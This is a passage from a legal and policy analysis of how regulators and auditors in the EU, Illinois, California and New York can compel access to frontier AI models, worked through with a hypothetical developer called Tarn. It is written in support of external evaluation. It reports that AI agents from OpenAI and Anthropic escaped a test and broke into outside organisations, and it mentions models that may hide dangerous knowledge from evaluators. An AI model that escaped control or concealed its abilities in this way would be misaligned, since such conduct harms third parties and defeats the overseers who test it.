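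Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If the Commission asked for access to one of these models today, the developer would probably argue that it did not have to provide it yet.

Article 92 may not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If only Tarn's own engineers used a more capable successor to its current model, Tarn could argue that the successor fell outside Article 92.

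The AI Office would have some good replies. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Developers must also tell the Commission about such a model while they are still building it, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models until their release. And if Tarn's engineers used the successor every day to write the software that Tarn sells, they would be doing more than research on it. But the preamble also repeats the research exemption, and no court has decided how far it goes. If the greatest risks arise inside companies before release, this is the largest gap in the EU's powers.

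### What an access decision can demand

The Act mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission added details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. A decision can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, as well as the means and conditions of access and a time limit. Without such minimums, a developer could technically comply with a decision by providing a connection too slow for the evaluators to finish their tests.

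Besides access to the weights, source code and hosting machines, the Commission can ask to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access "may include but is not limited to" every level that employees have. The Commission could therefore ask for something no employee normally gets, such as a copy of the model with its safety training removed, if Tarn could make one. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended that the regulation mention such versions by name, but it doesn't. The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

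The Commission's power to have logging disabled was among the most disputed. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that logs help developers detect intruders, and that disabling them conflicts with the Act's requirement to protect models with systemic risk. Uuk replied, in effect, that a developer who can watch the Commission's tests can adapt the model to pass them. Both concerns are reasonable. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality, so Tarn should be able to keep the logs that show who entered its buildings and networks. CCIA Europe suggested controlled evaluation environments as an alternative, and the Commission could still choose one.

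The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and evidence that appears at first sight to show an infringement. The Commission kept this power despite an objection from CCIA Europe, which argued that the Act gives such emergency powers only over AI systems, the products built on models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to those powers.

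This objection could succeed in court. Article 101 authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining developers, and an order to keep a model off the market is hard to describe as either. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only allows it to act sooner.

### Who carries out the evaluation

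The Commission can use its own staff to evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it. It can choose experts through open calls, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through public procurement. CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel because the panel's job includes alerting the AI Office to risks, so a member might evaluate a model that the panel had already called dangerous.

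Each expert must declare any interests, keep the developer's information confidential and maintain appropriate security. The Commission must consider an expert's ties to any developer and any earlier evaluations the expert did for it. It may end an appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances puts their independence in serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

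These rules are looser than those for the experts who assess drugs. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, Uuk notes, and its rules also cover informal advisory roles. The AI regulation requires the Commission to look at contracts over at least 12 months, but doesn't disqualify experts for any particular contract. Uuk accepted that strict rules would be impractical at first, because many of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. He proposed letting them in freely until August 2028 and then tightening the rules. He also wanted to bar experts from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment, but the final regulation doesn't do this, so an expert could evaluate Tarn's model in the spring and take a job at Tarn in the autumn.

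The Commission published its draft of the regulation in March 2026 and changed several details before adopting it in July. Developers gained some procedural rights, but the access power remained about as broad as in the draft.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Access could include every level that employees have | Access can include those levels and go beyond them |
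| Logging | The developer could have to "disable and remove" it | The developer can have to disable it |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal procedure | The developer can submit reasoned observations |
| Expert's ties to developers | Contracts over the previous 12 months | Contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and a declaration of interests |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
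| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of reasons for reopening is not exhaustive |

The final regulation also requires that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. This partly addresses CCIA Europe's objection that access in the draft was unlimited. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to treat access as a last resort and to give developers at least four weeks to respond to findings, but the final regulation includes neither requirement.

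### Tarn refuses

Suppose in February 2027 the AI Office sends Tarn a request under Article 91 for the full results of its biological-weapons tests. Tarn released its model in 2026, so the extra time for older models doesn't apply. Tarn sends a four-page summary that reports no serious problems and leaves out the results themselves.

On 5 April the Commission adopts an access decision on both grounds, that Tarn's answer was insufficient and that the model may pose a systemic risk. The decision requires Tarn, by 26 April, to provide the model on sale, a version without safety filters and the model's raw reasoning, and to allow inspection of its internal states on Tarn's own servers. Two experts will evaluate the model over six weeks.

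Tarn can ask for more time, but it must give its reasons before the deadline passes. Suppose it gets one more week, until 3 May. Its lawyers then consider how to resist.

They might argue that the Commission is asking for too much and that an API would do, but this argument is weak here. The evaluators want to find out whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or is merely refusing to share it, and an ordinary API can't show them that. The argument would be strong if the Commission were checking whether Tarn had published a copyright policy, because nobody needs the weights for that.

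Tarn might also object to one of the experts because she advised a competitor 18 months earlier. The Commission may consider work from that long ago, but it doesn't have to remove her. The regulation doesn't pause the deadline while the Commission considers the objection. Tarn's lawyers could point to an apparent drafting error. The clause on ending an appointment refers to observations under paragraph 4, but the right to submit them is in paragraph 5. A court would probably read the clause as the Commission intended.

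If the decision also covered Tarn's unreleased successor, the research exemption would be its best defence, but only for that model.

Finally, Tarn could ask the EU's General Court to annul the access decision. It would have two months and ten days to do so, until mid-June. A lawsuit does not suspend the decision, so Tarn would have to ask the court separately for a suspension and show that waiting for a judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Tarn could argue that a judgment cannot undo the disclosure of its secrets to outsiders. The Commission would answer that the experts will work on Tarn's servers and are bound to secrecy. Tarn might also invoke its fundamental rights.

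On 3 May, Tarn gives the experts only a customer account. The Commission opens proceedings and, on Thursday 1 July, notifies Tarn of its preliminary findings. The reply period starts on the next working day, so Tarn's deadline cannot be earlier than 22 July. Its reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. Tarn receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted file.

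In October the Commission fines Tarn €30 million, half the maximum for a company with €2 billion in turnover. Tarn can appeal, but the Court could increase the fine. The Commission could have imposed the fine up to five years after Tarn's refusal ended. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

Tarn has now paid €30 million, or is contesting it, and the experts have still not seen the weights. The obvious remedy would be a daily penalty until Tarn complied, but Tarn would have a respectable argument that nothing authorised the Commission to impose one. Uuk pointed out that the Act and the draft regulation both refer to "periodic penalty payments" without setting out the grounds, the procedure or the maximum amounts, and the final regulation has the same gap.

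If Tarn kept refusing, the Commission could fine it again or use Article 93 to have the model withdrawn from the EU market. The threat of withdrawal should be much more persuasive than the fine for a company that earns much of its revenue in Europe, but a developer with few European customers might prefer to leave.

### Who else gets access

The Commission's power would not help the audit firm or the institute researcher who wrote to Tarn. Even if the Commission's experts found something alarming, she might not hear about it, because the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the results. Uuk had asked for published summaries with trade secrets removed.

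The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives outsiders more access, but only to companies that sign it. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its obligations under the Act. Developers that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

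Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories test a model with systemic risk themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. A signatory can skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

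Signatories also promise to give an "adequate number" of external evaluators free access to their models after release. This access covers the most capable versions on the market, their raw reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories agree not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A signatory can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

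If Tarn signed the Code, the researcher could apply, but Tarn would write the selection criteria and choose among the applicants. She could not sue under the Code if Tarn rejected her. Her best course would be to tell the AI Office, which could ask Tarn how many evaluators it had admitted and why it considered that number adequate. The Office has already published a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and sought advice on evaluators embedded in companies (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

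Under Article 74 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must give national authorities full access to documentation and to training and testing data where the authorities need it for their work. An authority can get source code only if it shows that it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that it has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. This condition is close to the last-resort rule that CCIA Europe wanted for general-purpose models. These powers will have little use for some time, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

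The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, goes further for private auditors and researchers. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and not try to influence them unduly. The company chooses its auditor, as a developer will in Illinois, but it can't choose one that has sold it other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit.

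Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a researcher who is independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure may apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's data. Her project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or ways to reduce them, and she must publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to meet the request.

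| Rule | Who gets access | What they can examine | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office staff and appointed experts | General-purpose models, including weights | The Commission |
| Code of Practice | External evaluators | Versions on sale, raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures | The developer |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents, data and sometimes source code of high-risk systems | Member states |
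| DSA, Article 37 | Hired auditors | A large platform's relevant data and premises | The platform |
| DSA, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Platform data needed for an approved project | A national regulator |

The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for AI developers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A separate rule in Article 40 covers that access.

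EU lawmakers had therefore written a workable procedure for outside researchers two years before they passed the AI Act, but they did not include one for AI models in the Act. A researcher could run approved experiments on a developer's servers without holding a copy of the model's weights. Lawmakers may have thought the weights too dangerous to share with university departments, but that is a better reason to control access than to omit it.

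### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking about security, how developers monitor the use of their models, and how much access they give external evaluators. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

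If a developer ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, and the developer risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. An OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

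The formal requests matter for model access because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if it finds that the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. Documents that a company volunteers don't come under Article 91. With these requests, the Office has taken the step required before such an evaluation, whether or not it plans one.

Some lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission could not use Article 92 to examine a model that had escaped during a test, unless the model was also on the market. That exception may matter in the Hugging Face breach, because The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship, Sol. A developer would struggle to argue that a model it was selling to the public became a research prototype whenever its own staff tested it.

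The best-known dispute over access to a model involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos models because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic had offered it access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In June 2026, a US export order cut ENISA off, while some companies, including Cisco, kept access to an early version, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's public response was mild, as reported in the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

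ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then the Commission's power to compel access had been in force for over a month, but a spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA has no power of its own under Article 92, and the Commission might have had trouble showing that a model available only to a few approved partners was on the EU market.

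The export order suggests a defence that Tarn's lawyers did not have. If an American developer's own government forbade it to show a model to foreign officials, the developer would have to break either American or European law. Neither Article 92 nor Article 101 excuses a developer in that position. The developer would argue that it had no lawful choice and so had not refused intentionally or negligently. The Commission might accept this when setting a fine, but the evaluators still wouldn't have access to the model.

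The Commission seems in no hurry to test these questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Limited staff may be another reason for caution. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Examining a frontier model's weights for six weeks would occupy several of the 40, and the Office would need to hire or appoint others who know how to do it.

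## What do US states require developers to show auditors?

Unlike the European Commission, officials in the three states with frontier AI laws cannot order access to a model. Illinois comes closest, because it will require large developers to hire auditors and show them "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. California and New York mostly require developers to publish and report information about themselves. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the Illinois audit.

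### Who has to hire an auditor in Illinois

In May 2026 the Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which began as Senate Bill 315, by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning any private person or company that trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold for a frontier model, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting training into stages.

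The Act requires only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to hire an auditor. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly counts affiliates' revenue toward that threshold. A developer with combined revenue of $400 million would not need an audit, even if its model were among the best in the world, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours.

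Developers must have a frontier AI framework from the same day the audit duty begins, so the first auditors may have little history to check. A developer that has just become large gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The firm that Tarn chooses must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Tarn may pay the firm, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

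The Illinois Act bans financial interests between developer and auditor but does not define them, which weakens the ban. Owning Tarn's shares must count, but a lucrative consulting contract might not. The EU's Digital Services Act explicitly excludes auditors that have recently sold related services to the platform. Illinois also lets Tarn replace a demanding auditor with a more accommodating one the following year.

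### What the auditor sees, and what officials see

The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything Tarn publishes under the Act, and to any other materials she reasonably needs. Tarn may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make her read the materials on its premises, stop her from copying or removing them, restrict her note-taking and bind her to confidentiality. Most of this seems reasonable for a company whose secrets are worth billions, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare 40 test reports. The Act does not expressly require that the security rules leave her able to do the audit. If they made it impossible, she would have to argue that they also denied her the access she is entitled to.

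Her report must describe the methods she used and the kind of information she reviewed. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, Tarn must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Tarn may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

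Officials can ask for the report too, but Tarn may redact their copy on the same grounds. Legislators weakened this part of the bill before passing it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed on 11 May, would have let a developer redact the officials' copy only as far as federal law required. It would also have started audits a year earlier.

The Attorney General could still argue for a fuller copy. The Act permits only necessary redactions, and a passage that Tarn must hide from competitors may not need hiding from an official who will keep it confidential. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law, which would be odd if officials could never obtain one. Tarn would answer that the exemption is meant for copies that reach the state in other ways, such as during a lawsuit.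 In any case, Tarn must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the report should still exist if the state sues.

Employees who work on these risks are another source of information. The Act prohibits a developer from retaliating against them for telling the state about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection probably doesn't extend to the outside auditor, who may have signed Tarn's confidentiality terms. If Tarn withholds something from her, she can most safely record the withholding in her own report.

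### Does "materials" include the model?

The Illinois Act does not explicitly allow auditors to test a model, nor does it rule this out. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* nevertheless describes the law as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems".

Tarn's lawyers would begin with the purpose of the audit, which is to check compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to write and follow a framework, publish reports about its models and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. An auditor can check most of this by reading records and interviewing staff. The only materials the access clause names are unredacted versions of published documents. The security rules, which restrict note-taking and provide for on-premise review, also seem designed for someone reading files.

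They would add that the Act defines "frontier model" and "model weight" but mentions neither in the access clause, though legislators could have done so if they had meant to include models. Elsewhere, the Act requires a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which suggests that evaluating models is separate from the annual audit.

The auditor's lawyers would stress the word "all" and the statement that access is "not limited to" the documents named. The May draft covered only "unredacted materials as necessary". Nobody can redact a model in the ordinary sense, so that wording suggested it meant documents. The final version made unredacted documents one example of a wider category.

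The clause also bases access on what the auditor needs to meet her obligations, which include following generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors sometimes repeat a client's check themselves instead of relying on the client's record of it. An auditor of Tarn could argue that rerunning a safety test is the same technique.

The definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available to a third party mainly for evaluation, so Tarn could let an auditor use an unreleased model without first publishing the transparency report that a release requires. This removes one practical objection to giving the auditor access. But it also shows that the drafters had considered outside evaluation of models and still left models out of the access clause.

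Tarn probably has the better argument about the word's ordinary meaning. A court could still find that an auditor needs to use the model to check a particular promise in the framework, because the test is what is reasonably necessary and some promises are hard to verify from documents alone. The clause is much harder to read as a general right to inspect the weights.

### An auditor asks for the unreleased model

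Suppose it is autumn 2028 and Tarn has hired an audit firm. In its framework, Tarn promises to test every new model on 400 set questions about biological weapons before its staff use the model extensively. If the model answers more than 20% correctly, Tarn will add safeguards before that use begins. Tarn's engineers have been using an unreleased model since June. The records show that the model answered 11% correctly.

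The lead auditor finds this strange, because the weaker model that Tarn already sells got 19%. She makes three requests:

1. To put the same 400 questions to the unreleased model again.
2. To ask it 50 harder questions that she has written herself.
3. To fine-tune a copy of it and see whether its score rises.

Tarn can't refuse simply because the model is unreleased. The Illinois Act defines a frontier model by its training, not its release, and a framework must cover the risks of using models internally. Illinois law is clearer here than the EU's AI Act, whose research exemption might protect an unreleased model from the Commission.

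Her request to repeat the 400 questions is strong because Tarn promised to run that test and act on the result, and she has a specific reason to doubt the record. Tarn's best reply would be to offer something less intrusive, such as the model's full answers from June, or a repeat of the test by Tarn's engineers while she watches. If that would settle her doubt, access to the model may not be reasonably necessary. Many auditors would accept the supervised repeat, which would be sensible for both sides.

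The 50 new questions are much harder to justify. They might show that Tarn's test is too easy, which would be useful to know, but Tarn never promised a harder one. The Act lets each developer define its own thresholds and methods, and the auditor checks whether Tarn followed them. The auditor would have a better case if Tarn had promised in its framework to use tests that "reflect the model's full abilities", since she could then claim to be checking that promise.

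The framework gives an auditor even less basis for asking to fine-tune the model, unless Tarn promised to test fine-tuned versions. An auditor can therefore ask to use more of the model when Tarn promises more about its testing. Tarn may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days. The auditor could still check whether Tarn kept the old promise while it was in force.

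If Tarn refuses all three requests, the Act provides no quick way to settle the dispute. The auditor can say in her report that she could not verify the June result. Since Tarn has to publish the report, an unexplained gap might embarrass it more than any fine. The auditor could also decline to certify that Tarn had substantially complied.

The Attorney General could sue over the incomplete audit, but the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of revenue for even the smallest developer that needs an audit. The Act does not mention court orders requiring a developer to open its model, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact. The Commission could fine Tarn up to €60 million for the same refusal.

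### New York's missing audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) also covers large developers of frontier models. The version the legislature first passed required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it now requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

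Sources disagree about New York's audit requirements. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York required a single independent audit when a developer became large enough for the law to apply. But Latham & Watkins found no equivalent to the Illinois audit in New York law, and Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois audit as a significant step beyond the laws of both other states.

The lawyers are probably right. An early version of the New York bill included a third-party audit, but legislators seem to have dropped the audit before passing the bill in June 2025. When ARI listed states with audit proposals that November, it named Illinois and Michigan but not New York. A developer subject only to New York's law should therefore expect to have to write reports but not to give an auditor access.

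### How California moved from audits to disclosure

California nearly required audits two years before Illinois did. Starting in 2026, its Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, according to LegiPlex's summary of the bill. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted report, but it is unclear whether Illinois officials can do the same.

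Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its critics focused mainly on provisions other than the audit clause. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists objections to new liability for harm caused by AI, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and identity checks on cloud computing customers. Newsom said the bill would impose stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

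After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Senate Bill 53, the lighter bill that followed, became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

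California's SB 53 addresses auditors mainly through the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new model. The report must state how far third parties were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. A developer that let nobody outside test its model could write "none" and comply. Customers and journalists might then ask why, which may persuade some developers to invite evaluators but is unlikely to sway a company that has already decided to turn them away.

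ARI argued that without outside verification, California could enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It also pointed out that a developer could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. The Illinois audit addresses the first problem better than the second, because an auditor can catch Tarn breaking its commitments but can't require it to make demanding ones.

### Auditors that nobody has to hire

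On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers or systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing the bill before its final amendments, called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" because they could judge whether a system or model exceeded the legal minimum.

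Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a state agency must set it up by 1 January 2029, and that from then on nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

Neither law appears to require a developer to give an auditor access. SB 813 covers who can become an IVO, and AB 1405 restricts who may do certain audits. According to CIO Dive, companies "may seek out" independent testing at present, and the two laws mainly govern the firms that offer it. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) likewise describes a framework for organisations that "can assess" systems and models. So Tarn could ignore a request for access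 from a state-designated IVO.

The register might even reduce the number of people who can audit Tarn, although probably not by much. A small firm that checks safety records would need to register, but a researcher who tests Tarn's public model for dangerous abilities shouldn't need to, because she is not assessing Tarn's internal controls. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

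As AB 1405 stood in 2025, an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information in response to a subpoena or an official inquiry from a regulator, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If the enacted law includes this provision, a regulator investigating Tarn could ask Tarn's auditor for the information she had seen. This would help only if Tarn had hired an auditor.

California now has rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois, which does require it, has no official list of auditors. The two approaches would work well together, and a later California law could require developers to choose an auditor from the state's register or give access to an independent verification organization (IVO).

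### The proposal to put state evaluators inside companies

On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, introduced a bill that would go much further. Assembly Bill 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act (ASSURE Act), would rewrite SB 53 and place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" with large frontier developers. Embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. Under the bill the state would assign them, so Tarn could not go without one or pick the least demanding candidate.

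Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as one reason for the bill. It was unclear whether that attack, or any other incident in the past year, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. Much of what the public knew therefore came from companies that had chosen to disclose it. The bill would require developers to report such incidents, normally within 24 hours.

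The bill would also define large companies by their spending on frontier AI research and development, with a threshold of more than $100 million a year, instead of by their revenue. That would include a laboratory with an excellent model but few customers, which the Illinois audit requirement does not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

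The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or make a developer disclose information about one. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the office could also suspend a model's training, use or release. If Tarn shut out an evaluator, the evaluator could then turn to an agency with the power to stop the model, which should influence Tarn more than a $1 million penalty would.

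Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify whether evaluators could run their own tests, inspect the weights or publish what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI bargained hardest with their own evaluators over these points, and companies will probably fight over them again as the bill moves through the legislature. An evaluator embedded at a company without the right to query its unreleased model would learn less than a good auditor in Illinois.

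A companion bill, Senate Bill 27, would require developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. The verifier would presumably need access to records of the developer's machines, but not necessarily to its models.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both bills, and Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form once its authors have fixed some technical problems. He may be right, but the legislature also passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign AB 1. Congress might also override state laws of this kind before then.

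| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Does it open the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit by a firm the developer hires | Disputed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Apparently none | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure of any third-party involvement | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, with the register due by 2029 | Standards for auditors, but apparently no duty to hire one | No |
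| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly compliance audit, with an unredacted report for the Attorney General on request | Never settled |
| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | Evaluators assigned by the state | Depends on the final terms |

### What a lawsuit can open

A state that has no power to inspect a model may still be able to get access to it by suing the developer. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The complaint is about how OpenAI built and ran its systems, not about turning away an auditor, so access to the models would be a way to prove the case or part of the remedy.

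A party that needed access to a model to prove its case would seek it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. California's rules allow a party to inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's documents, objects and electronically stored information. This wording is much more useful to an evaluator than "materials" because it expressly mentions testing and covers model weights, which are electronically stored information.

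The state could start by requesting the logs from July, the instructions given to the agents and any internal warnings about the test environment. It could then ask to have its experts run the models involved to see whether the safeguards would have stopped them. The outside researchers OpenAI invited to investigate the break-in could not query the main model, but the state's experts could ask a judge to order that access.

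OpenAI would probably object that the request was too broad and would expose its trade secrets. The judge could limit the tests, or require the experts to work on OpenAI's machines and forbid them to share what they saw. Courts already handle sensitive AI evidence this way. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on computers OpenAI had set up. If a company disobeys a discovery order, the judge can fine it or treat disputed facts as proved, and in extreme cases can decide the case against it.

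Discovery is a poor substitute for a regular audit, though. The state needs a plausible legal claim before it can begin, and it can demand only evidence relevant to that claim. A suit over a break-in in July 2026 gives the state little reason to examine a model that OpenAI trains in 2028. The process can take years, and a confidentiality order may keep the findings from the public. OpenAI could also settle before any expert examined a model.

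A settlement or a final order could give auditors longer-lasting access. If California won, it could ask for an injunction requiring OpenAI to improve its safeguards and let an independent monitor check them. Volkswagen had to accept an outside monitor after it cheated on diesel emissions tests. A judge could specify which of an AI company's models the monitor may test and how often, and could punish a refusal as contempt of court. The order would have to relate to what OpenAI had done wrong, so a court would be unlikely to give the monitor access to every model the company makes.

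The patients in *Dahl* won their injunction only because the drug company had broken a promise. Similarly, a state suing a developer has to show that the developer broke a legal duty. Tarn has not hurt anyone so far or promised outsiders anything, so California would have little basis for suing it.

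## What can the US federal government compel?

No federal statute gives outside auditors a general right to examine AI models. Unlike the European Commission, no federal agency can order a developer to provide access to a frontier model just to check whether it is safe. Some regulators can examine AI used in their own field, as the FDA does when it reviews software that counts as a medical device. For frontier models in general, the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and on older statutes written for other purposes.

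### What developers have agreed to

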